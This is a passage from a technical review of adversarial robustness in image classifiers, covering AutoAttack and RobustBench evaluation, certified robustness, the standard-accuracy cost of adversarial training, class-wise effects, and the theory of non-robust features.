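On the first two models, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result, so a tester could have used any of them. On the others, a single badly chosen attack would have made the model look far more robust than it is. Atzmon's model has the same problem that multiplied weights cause. Its scores are so large that the cross-entropy gradient is almost always zero, and Croce and Hein got a much more accurate result by dividing the scores by a constant. On Xiao's model, FAB failed on every image, leaving accuracy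 at the standard 79.28%, while Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four, lowered it the most.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack and measured lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a test that used far more computation, restarting its attack 180 times.

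### What RobustBench admits, and why it also accepts adaptive attacks

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack to run RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, with separate rankings for different datasets and perturbation sets. The per-value limit used so far, written ℓ∞, is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Another limit, written ℓ2, applies to the overall distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and is 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Figures from different rankings are not comparable. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models across four rankings and found a mean robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 of 53.44% under the ℓ∞ limit and 76.36% under the ℓ2 limit.

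The maintainers exclude three types of model: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness when classifying, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These features can make standard attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool. The rules also exclude some genuine defences, since randomness can improve robustness. Croce and colleagues intend to relax the rules if a reliable standard test for such models appears. Each entry needs a public paper, and its developers must provide the model so that the maintainers can run the test themselves.

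Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, researchers may design defences that suit it, intentionally or not. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained as the "best known" figure. For example, AutoAttack cut the claimed robust accuracy of Xiao's model from 52.4% to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one cut it further, to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

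In another example, from the top of the ranking, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took Bartoldson's model, which had 73.71% robust accuracy, and added a step that removes small variations in the network's internal values. Their paper, *MeanSparse*, reported a record 75.28% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the step seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. According to RobustBench, adaptive attacks then reduced both results to below those of the unmodified models, to 73.10% with an attack that used a smooth substitute when calculating gradients, and to 42.25% on CIFAR-100. The unmodified models may not have faced equally determined attacks, but there is no longer any evidence that the step helps. Bunzel still gives the 75.28% figure and calls the model the most robust, so readers should always look up the best known accuracy as well.

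### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the images that a model might meet, so even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty. If a model is right on a share p of n test images, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.30 percentage points at an accuracy of 90% and 0.44 points at 74%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a measured robust accuracy of 74% it runs from 73.1% to 74.9%. This interval doesn't account for whether the attack was strong enough.

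Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they differ matter. Suppose model A withstands the attack on 260 images where model B fails, and B withstands it on 220 where A fails. A leads by 40 images, or 0.4 points. The standard error of the lead is about √(260 + 220), or 22 images, so the lead is less than two standard errors and could well be due to chance. Papers seldom publish these counts. Many adjacent models in the RobustBench table, which Croce and colleagues publish with their software, differ by 0.05 points (five images) or less, so their order means very little.

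Smaller test sets increase the sampling error. Croce and Hein tested ImageNet models on 1,000 images, where the standard error at 28% accuracy is 1.4 points. The formula doesn't account for weak attacks or for variation between training runs, which a researcher can measure only by training the model several times. The 1.57-point gain claimed for MeanSparse disappeared even though it was well outside sampling error.

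### Certified robustness

Some researchers try to prove robustness instead of testing it. For each test input, a program called a verifier tries to prove that no alteration in the perturbation set can change the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line of arithmetic. Classifier B in the earlier comparison keeps a margin of 0.34 after the worst permitted alteration, so no such alteration can change its answer. A deep network does not allow such an exact calculation, so the verifier usually uses pessimistic bounds on the scores and may fail to find a proof even when the model is robust on that input.

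The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified and the tested figure. A certified figure above the tested one would mean there is a mistake somewhere, and *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses AutoAttack to check for this. The two figures can be very close. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3, for which AutoAttack measured 93.96%, leaving an uncertainty of 0.64 points. The 96.38% previously reported for that model was too high.

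On CIFAR-10 the difference is much larger. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) cites two seven-layer networks trained to maximise provable robustness at 8/255. Their accuracies under attack were 36.11% and 36.02%, so no verifier could certify more than that. The same network trained with PGD reached 35.93%, which suggests that training for proofs did not reduce the robustness of these small networks. But the highest accuracy under attack for any model is 73.71%, from a far larger network, and exact proof methods do not scale to networks of that size.

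Randomised smoothing works with large networks. It classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem guarantees with high probability that no alteration below a certain ℓ2 distance will change that answer. More noise allows guarantees over longer distances but makes the images harder to recognise. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), an ImageNet model with little noise had 81.1% standard accuracy, 71.9% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5, and 0% at 1.0. With four times as much noise, it had 66.2% standard accuracy and 54.0% certified accuracy at 1.0. These distances are small. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an alteration of 0.5 changes each value by about a third of one brightness step.

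On CIFAR-10, the same method certified about 56% at a distance of 0.5, while the best tested accuracy at that distance is 84.97%. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims 78.2% certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 with 90.14% standard accuracy. This result should be independently confirmed before anyone relies on it. Smoothing is less suitable for per-value limits. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that verifiers that use no randomness certified more CIFAR-10 images than smoothing did at both 2/255 and 8/255.

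### Alterations the model was not trained on

A certificate or a good AutoAttack result applies to one perturbation set, and attackers may choose alterations outside it. To measure how much this matters, Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models against per-value changes of up to 4/255, rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to three pixels, and alterations with an ℓ1 limit. The ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. Their limit of 2000/255 let the attacker switch seven pixel values from black to white. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images, for an attacker who picks whichever permitted kind of alteration works on each image.

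| Alterations used in training | Per-value attack only | Per-value or ℓ1 | Per-value or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Per-value | 71.0 | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ℓ1 | 53.4 | 53.1 | |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0 | | 0.0 |
| Both kinds in the column heading | | 61.1 | 65.7 |

The model trained on per-value changes looks robust until the attacker is allowed to rotate the picture. The model trained on ℓ1 changes kept most of its accuracy under the per-value attack. Robustness to one kind of change therefore sometimes carries over to another, but not always.

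Training on both kinds helps a great deal, although each of these two models is less robust than the best that separate models achieved. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some such conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task, where one input number nearly always shows the right class and many others each give weak evidence of it. A classifier that relies on the single strong number resists small changes to every value, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse that number. A classifier that adds up the weak evidence resists the ℓ1 attacker but fails when every value shifts slightly. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier for this task does better than guessing. Real images need not behave like this, but the measured results suggest a similar conflict.

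An attacker can also combine methods. When Tramèr and Boneh applied a smaller rotation and a smaller per-value change to the same image, the accuracy of the model trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, extended such tests to 16 CIFAR-10 models and nine types of attack, including colour changes, elastic distortions and small movements of individual pixels, each at 20 strengths. They divided a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a small network trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. The best average score was 67.76, and the best score for a model's worst attack was 3.30. Every model did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. The worst-case score is a harsh measure because one failure among 180 tests decides it, but it is relevant to security because an attacker needs only one attack that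 works.

Methods that improve ordinary robust accuracy do not always help here. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, extra synthetic training images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same, and larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones on both scores. The model with the second-best average, 65.44, was trained only on ℓ2 alterations, with a million synthetic images. Its average was close to the best model's, which was trained on three kinds of alteration.

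A model's robust accuracy at one ε also gives little idea of its accuracy against an attacker who uses a larger ε. Croce and Hein measured the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model, which used a defence other than adversarial training, at 47.97% with ε = 4/255 and 9.92% with ε = 8/255.

An attacker can also use a patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, to change a small area of the picture as much as necessary. Tests that limit the change to each value exclude patches, and neither RobustBench's main rankings nor MultiRobustBench's nine attacks include them. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high place in either whether a model resists patches.

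Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on foggy images. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog, Croce and colleagues found that a model with standard training classified 74.4% correctly, while three models trained against per-value changes classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves accuracy on average across their full set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur.

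### Judging a claimed result

Anyone reading a claim of robustness should check the following:

- The authors state the perturbation set and ε, and compare their model only with others tested under the same conditions.
- They ran the full AutoAttack on the finished model, and it gave no warning.
- If the model contains rounding, randomness, an inner optimisation or any other unusual step, someone has attacked that step specifically, preferably someone who did not design it.
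- The gain is larger than sampling error, and it appears in more than one training run.
- They give standard accuracy too, beside that of a similar model with standard training.
- They test any other alterations that a real attacker could easily use.

Athalye and his co-authors list several results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
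- Random sampling within the perturbation set finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger ε barely lowers robust accuracy.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero even with no limit on ε. Once the attacker has turned all the pictures into the same grey, the model gives them all one label and can be right on at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If the measured accuracy is still 40%, the attack isn't working.

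## How much standard accuracy is lost, and when the loss is worth paying

The best-known measurement of the cost comes from the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained in 2017. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, set its results beside those of standard training:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 95.2% | 87.3% |
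| Robust accuracy | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered this network's standard accuracy by 7.9 points and raised its robust accuracy by 42.3 points. The network classified every training image correctly after either standard or adversarial training, so the drop in standard accuracy appears only on new images.

These figures are out of date. The robust accuracies were measured with a PGD attack that is weaker than AutoAttack, and later models do much better on both measures (Bartoldson's best has 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy). But the comparison includes a standard model, which many later papers leave out. Without one, a reader who sees that a robust model has 84% standard accuracy can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by two points or ten.

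### Accuracy gaps across 186 models

Bunzel calculated the missing comparisons for 186 models in four RobustBench rankings. The accuracy gap is a robust model's standard accuracy minus that of a chosen baseline, a model with standard training, so a negative gap is a loss. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points for several baselines. The numbers in brackets show how many models Bunzel found a published standard accuracy for with exactly the same architecture.

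| Ranking | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only | Gap to median published model | Gap to best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) | −11.41 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) | −7.11 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) | −24.34 | −29.47 |
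| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) | −9.48 | −17.88 |

The measured loss in standard accuracy can double depending on the baseline. On ImageNet, the mean loss is 8.5 points against the same architecture with standard training and 17.9 points against the best published model. The same architecture is the right baseline for measuring how adversarial training affects a given network. Someone choosing a model to deploy should compare the adversarially trained model with the best standard model they could use instead, which may have a different architecture and far more training data.

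The median is harder to interpret. The published ImageNet models range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy, and the lowest results come from models trained on only one or a few examples of each class. Nobody would deploy these models, but they lower the median and make robust models look better by comparison. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best standard model published by the same year. This hardly changed the gaps, because the CIFAR records date from 2019 and 2020 and the ImageNet record from 2022.

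The most robust models also tend to have higher standard accuracy than the rest. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit average 93.65% standard accuracy, about six points above the mean for that ranking. On average, they are 5.85 points less accurate than the best standard model. For the top ten in the other rankings, the average gap is 5.70 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. So each added point of robustness does not lower standard accuracy by a fixed amount. Raising β in TRADES increases robust accuracy at the expense of standard accuracy, but a better method or a larger network can improve both.

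Standard accuracy has also improved over time, though unevenly. Robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit averaged 87.14% in 2018, 84.56% in 2020, 93.16% in 2023 and 91.42% in 2024. On ImageNet, the average rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

The few positive gaps are all small. Two CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ2 limit beat their matched baselines by 0.40 and 0.17 points, and one ImageNet model beat its baseline by 0.39. Both CIFAR-10 baselines use related architectures rather than the same ones. The ImageNet baseline may be low, since Bunzel took many ImageNet baselines from a public collection and chose the versions trained with the original recipe over those trained with a later, improved one.

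### How far to trust the gaps

Bunzel took the standard-model baselines from other papers and public model collections instead of training them for this comparison, so differences in training recipe also affect the gaps. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. These substitutions make little difference on CIFAR-10, where the exact matches give similar results.

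The choice of baseline makes a large difference on CIFAR-100, and at least one baseline looks wrong. Bunzel reports a standard accuracy of 75.13% for the most robust model and a gap of −20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. Bunzel gives exactly the same accuracy for a related network, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the loss relative to that would be only 5.6 points. If other CIFAR-100 models have the same baseline, the mean of −17.47 exaggerates the loss. The figure of −13.96 from exact matches is safer, but it is based on only ten models.

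Extra training data biases the comparison in the opposite direction. About a quarter of the robust models in the two ℓ∞ CIFAR rankings used it, while the matched standard models mostly did not. Extra data usually raises standard accuracy, so it hides part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Bunzel also tried to calculate a separate "best" baseline without extra data, but it equals the ordinary one on all three datasets, probably because the filter let through models that did use extra data. Bunzel concedes that the labels behind the filter are imperfect. Some figure captions also contradict the tables, which are the ones to use. One caption puts the standard accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model at 64% or less, although the mean is 87.49%.

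The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, but papers from 2026 still report a loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarially trained networks that raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points against a set of attacks. Standard accuracy was modestly lower than without the addition, which the paper calls a common trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine recent ones that also try to reduce this trade-off on CIFAR-100, so researchers evidently do not consider it solved.

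The loss can be larger than it was in 2017. In Wang, Ding and Wang's fine-tuning experiments from 2026, adversarially training all the parameters lowered a ViT-B's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.2 points, measured from the same starting model. A trainer with an ordinary budget should expect a loss closer to this than to the 2.3 points by which Bartoldson's model falls short of a 96% baseline.

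### How the loss grows with ε

The size of the loss depends on ε. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network at three per-value limits, once on altered images only and once on batches in which half the images were unaltered. With standard training, the network had 92.20% standard accuracy, and its robust accuracy was less than 1% at all three limits.

| ε | Standard accuracy, all images altered | Robust accuracy, all altered | Standard accuracy, half altered | Robust accuracy, half altered |
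|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

When all images are altered, standard accuracy falls by 2.6 points at ε = 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255. Each doubling of ε slightly more than doubles the drop. At 8/255, mixing in unaltered images recovers 5.2 of the 12.6 points but lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

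The loss can be negligible on an easier task. The same group's MNIST network had 99.31% standard accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it had 99.36% at ε = 0.1, 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3, although these limits are far larger than those for CIFAR-10.

ImageNet shows the same dependence on ε, and also that larger networks lose less. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained three networks at a range of per-value limits. The table gives their standard accuracy:

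| ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 69.79% | 75.80% | 76.97% |
| 0.5/255 | 66.13% | 73.73% | 75.82% |
| 1/255 | 63.46% | 72.05% | 74.65% |
| 2/255 | 59.63% | 69.10% | 72.35% |
| 4/255 | 52.49% | 63.86% | 68.41% |
| 8/255 | 42.11% | 54.53% | 60.82% |

At 4/255, the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, ResNet-18 loses 17.3 points of standard accuracy, ResNet-50 loses 11.9, and WideResNet-50-2, which has wider layers, loses 8.6. At very small limits the loss disappears. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.05, ResNet-50 reached 75.59% and WideResNet-50-2 reached 77.17%, both within about one standard error of the same model's result with standard training. Such a small limit gives little protection.

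One theoretical result suggests that the loss should shrink much faster than it does as ε falls. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) compares the best possible standard classifier with the best possible robust one on a simplified task. Under a per-value limit and the least favourable settings for the task, the gap between them grows in proportion to ε², so halving ε should cut the loss to a quarter.

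The CIFAR-10 measurements do not follow that rule. Given the 12.6 points lost at 8/255, it predicts a loss of 0.8 points at 2/255, but Tsipras's network lost 2.6. On ImageNet, halving ε only reduces ResNet-50's accuracy loss to a little over half its original size. The theory describes ideal classifiers on artificial data, so these results don't refute it. The mismatch may mean that real training at small ε falls well short of what is possible. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues remark that practical algorithms rarely reach the near-perfect accuracy their result allows.

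### Some classes lose far more than others

An average loss of a few points can conceal a much larger loss on one class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared a small CIFAR-10 network, PreAct ResNet-18, after standard training and after PGD training at 8/255. The table gives the two classes with the highest errors after standard training and the two with the lowest:

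| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, standard training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Standard error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Increase in points | 23.5 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 17.3% | 33.6% | 65.7% | 59.2% |

The cat class loses eight times as many points of standard accuracy as the ship class and gains less than a third as much robustness. (The paper's text gives slightly different error rates for cats, 32.8% on unaltered images and 82.4% under attack.) Every class has the same number of training images, so the difference isn't due to a shortage of cat images.

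In the figures from Xu's group, the cat error was already about six times the car error under standard training, which doesn't support their description of the differences between classes as negligible. Adversarial training multiplied the errors of the four classes by between 1.8 and 3.4, and the ratio of cat errors to car errors hardly changed. Much of the gap between classes after adversarial training is therefore the earlier gap scaled up. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found gaps between classes under standard training, and adversarial training usually widened them. Networks of different designs had trouble with the same classes. They suspect that the cause is similarity between classes, with cats and dogs the obvious pair.

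Xu and colleagues prove, for a simple task, that adversarial training can favour an easy class at the expense of a hard one even when average accuracy barely changes. To see how, suppose each input is a single number. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two classes are equally common. The threshold with the fewest errors, about −0.34, misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

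If an attacker can move any input by 0.5, the worst case for each input is a shift towards the other class, so the robust classifier should set its threshold as if the two centres were at −1.5 and +1.5. The best threshold moves to about −0.08, closer to the hard class. On unaltered inputs, the easy class's error falls to 2.8% and the hard class's rises to 14.9%. Average error rises by only about 0.4 points, so someone who looked only at the average would miss nearly all of the change.

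Uneven accuracy across classes matters whenever some classes are more important than others. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose model is good on average but weak on the class "human", and add that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest class. A developer should therefore report standard and robust accuracy for each class. Some methods make robust accuracy more even across classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports large improvements for cats and deer, but slightly lower robust accuracy for some of the classes that were doing well.

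### Changes that no attacker made

Deployed models also receive images that differ from their training images for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera angle or an unfamiliar background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models on two collections of such images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken in people's own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

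The robust models lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as standard models on ImageNet-C but a larger proportion on ObjectNet, so the accuracy gap on ordinary test images understates the gap in unfamiliar surroundings.

Moayeri and colleagues attribute the extra loss to backgrounds. A model can learn that boats usually appear on water, which helps with most pictures of boats but not with one of a boat in a garage. To measure how much models depend on such clues, they tested them on pictures whose backgrounds had been replaced with one from another picture of the same class or from a random class. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the same class, while one trained against ℓ2 alterations of up to 5 lost 18.9%.

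Their explanation is that an ℓ2 limit caps the total change an attacker can make across the whole picture. If the model looks only at the boat, the attacker can use the whole allowance there. If it also looks at the water, the attacker has to divide the allowance, so a less reliable clue becomes worth using. A per-value limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can alter the water without altering the boat any less. The model then gains from the background only if the background clue is too strong for the permitted changes to erase.

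The measurements fit this account reasonably well. Nine of the ten models trained with an ℓ2 limit depended on backgrounds more than the standard model of the same design. Five of the ten trained with a per-value limit did, which is no more than chance would produce. In a second test, with pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water, the counts were ten for ℓ2 training and six for per-value training. The case against per-value training is therefore weaker, but someone using an ℓ2-trained model in surroundings unlike those in its training data should test it there first.

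### A gain when the model is a starting point

Robust models can be the better choice for someone who wants to adapt an existing network to a new task and has no interest in robustness at all. Salman and colleagues took ImageNet models and adapted them to 12 other image datasets in two ways. They either kept the network fixed and trained only a new final layer, or let training adjust every parameter. They then measured standard accuracy on the new task:

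| New task | Final layer only: standard model | Final layer only: robust model | All parameters: standard model | All parameters: robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft types | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Car models | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Flower species | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

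With only the final layer trained, the robust models were ahead on all 12 datasets, by 5.2 points on average. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for more than half of the combined gain across the 12 datasets. With all parameters trained, the average gain was only about 0.75 points, and there was no clear difference on several datasets.

The robust models were more accurate after being adapted to new tasks, although they were less accurate on the original task. For example, DenseNet-161 had 77.37% standard accuracy on ImageNet after standard training and 66.12% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit of 3. After both versions were adapted to CIFAR-10, the standard one reached 97.84% and the robust one 98.67%.

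The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and usually about ten times smaller for the other tasks, so anyone who wants this benefit has to try several values. Salman's group suspect that image resolution matters, because enlarging small pictures to ImageNet size spreads each detail over many pixels, making the detail harder to erase with a small alteration. The adaptation used ordinary training, so the adapted models may no longer be robust.

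### The break-even share of attacked inputs

Whether a loss of standard accuracy is worth paying depends first on how often someone attacks the model. Let L be the standard accuracy lost, G the robust accuracy gained and q the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. The robust model makes L more errors per hundred unaltered inputs and G fewer per hundred altered ones. The two effects balance when (1 − q)L = qG, which gives

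$$q = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If attackers alter a larger share of inputs than this, the robust model makes fewer errors overall. Here is the result for several of the models above:

| Robust model | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network, 8/255 | 7.9 | 42.3 | 15.7% |
| Bartoldson's, against a standard model at 96% | 2.32 | 73.71 | 3.1% |
| Bartoldson's, against a standard model at 99.5% | 5.82 | 73.71 | 7.3% |
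| Tsipras's network, 2/255 | 2.56 | 68.93 | 3.6% |
| Tsipras's network, 8/255 | 12.63 | 41.93 | 23.1% |
| Xu's network, cars only | 4.3 | 65.7 | 6.1% |
| Xu's network, cats only | 23.5 | 17.3 | 57.6% |

Both baselines for Bartoldson's model assume that the standard model has no robust accuracy. The 96% baseline is Bunzel's figure for a smaller network of the same family, since nobody has published one for a network of the right size. The 99.5% baseline is the best published CIFAR-10 result. With the 96% baseline and a million pictures a day, the robust model would make 23,200 more errors than the standard model if nobody attacked. If about 30,500 of those pictures were attacked, it would prevent as many errors as it caused.

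The figures in each row for Tsipras's network hold only if attackers keep to that row's limit, so the two rows do not show that a small ε is the better choice. The two rows for Xu's network show how misleading an average can be. The accuracy that adversarial training gains on altered pictures makes up for what it loses on unaltered ones if attackers alter one car picture in 16, but for cats they must alter more than half.

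The formula can also compare two robust models. At 8/255, leaving half of each training batch unaltered gives Tsipras's network 5.15 points more standard accuracy and 4.37 points less robust accuracy. Training on altered images alone is therefore better only if attackers alter more than 54% of inputs. Some papers, including *Robust Alignment*, rank methods by the plain average of standard and robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacked. Few systems are attacked nearly that often, so a deployer should usually give standard accuracy more weight than such a ranking does.

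All of these shares are only a first guide, partly because errors differ in cost. If an ordinary error costs c and an error under attack costs C, the break-even share becomes

$$q = \frac{cL}{cL+CG}$$

If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share for Mądry's network falls from 15.7% to 0.19%, or about one input in 540. For Bartoldson's model with the 96% baseline, it falls to about one in 3,200. An attack can also matter less than ordinary mistakes. Making a photo album mislabel a cat harms almost nobody, while several extra errors in every hundred pictures would annoy every user.

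A more serious difficulty is that attackers choose when and what to attack, so q is not a stable frequency. It may be close to zero for years and then jump when someone finds a way to profit. q also depends on the defence. Some attackers will give up when their usual method stops working, a benefit the formula leaves out. Others will switch to alterations outside the perturbation set, such as rotating the picture, and G may be close to zero against those.

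G also depends on the assumption that the attacker can't choose which picture to use. That is roughly true of someone who wants to get one particular banned photograph past a filter. But an attacker who has a copy of the model and can use any picture will test pictures privately and submit only one that works. Even with 73.71% robust accuracy, about one test picture in four will work, so this attacker needs to try about four on average. Adversarial training therefore adds a little computing time to the attack, while lowering the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

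## Why accuracy falls: predictive features that an attacker can reverse

Standard training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, even one that a small change to the input can reverse. Researchers call such a pattern a non-robust feature. Adversarial training pushes the model to ignore these features, so it loses the accuracy they provided on ordinary inputs. This is the best-known explanation of the accuracy gap. Experiments on images give it some support, but researchers disagree about whether it means the loss is unavoidable.

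### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consists of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

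The first number is a strong feature, which agrees with the class with probability p. Each of the others is a weak feature, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03 in the direction of the class. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

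An attacker who may change every number by up to ε = 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, after which its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The same attacker can do almost nothing to the strong feature, which would have to move by 1 to reach zero. The table compares a classifier that averages the weak features with one that uses only the strong feature:

| ε | Accuracy, weak features averaged | Accuracy, strong feature only |
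|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.72% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.13% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.00% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Someone who expects alterations of 0.02 or more does better with the strong feature, at a cost of nearly five points of standard accuracy.

A cleverer classifier might seem able to avoid this choice, but Theorem 2.1 in the same paper rules that out. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's ε is at least 2η, then

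$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, which gives these limits:

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

### Why the limit holds, whatever the classifier

The proof depends on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature points to the wrong class while the weak features still come from the right one. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is wrong on 1% of all inputs, so it misclassifies at most a fifth of these conflicting inputs.

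Now the attacker leaves the strong feature alone and shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. This gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have if the input belonged to that class. The strong feature was right in 95% of inputs, and these now look just like conflicting inputs but have the opposite correct answer. The classifier therefore gets them right only as often as it got real conflicting inputs wrong, which is at most a fifth of the time, or 19% of all inputs.

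On the remaining 5% of inputs, every feature now points to the wrong class. The classifier gets one of these right only if it also makes mistakes on inputs where all the features agree. Such mistakes count towards the 1% allowance and gain less robust accuracy, so they can't raise the limit.

This argument applies to any classifier, whether it is a linear rule, a deep network or an infinitely large lookup table. It also holds for a training set of any size, so more data does not help. A classifier with perfect knowledge of the distribution would combine the strong and weak features and be right about 99.95% of the time, but the theorem limits its robust accuracy to about 1%. Standard training approaches this classifier as the training set grows.

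A second theorem compares standard and adversarial training on the same task. It applies to soft-margin support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, and requires slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 when d = 10,000). Standard training produces a classifier with over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, because an attacker can take away more than each one contributes on average. The resulting classifier's standard and robust accuracy are both p.

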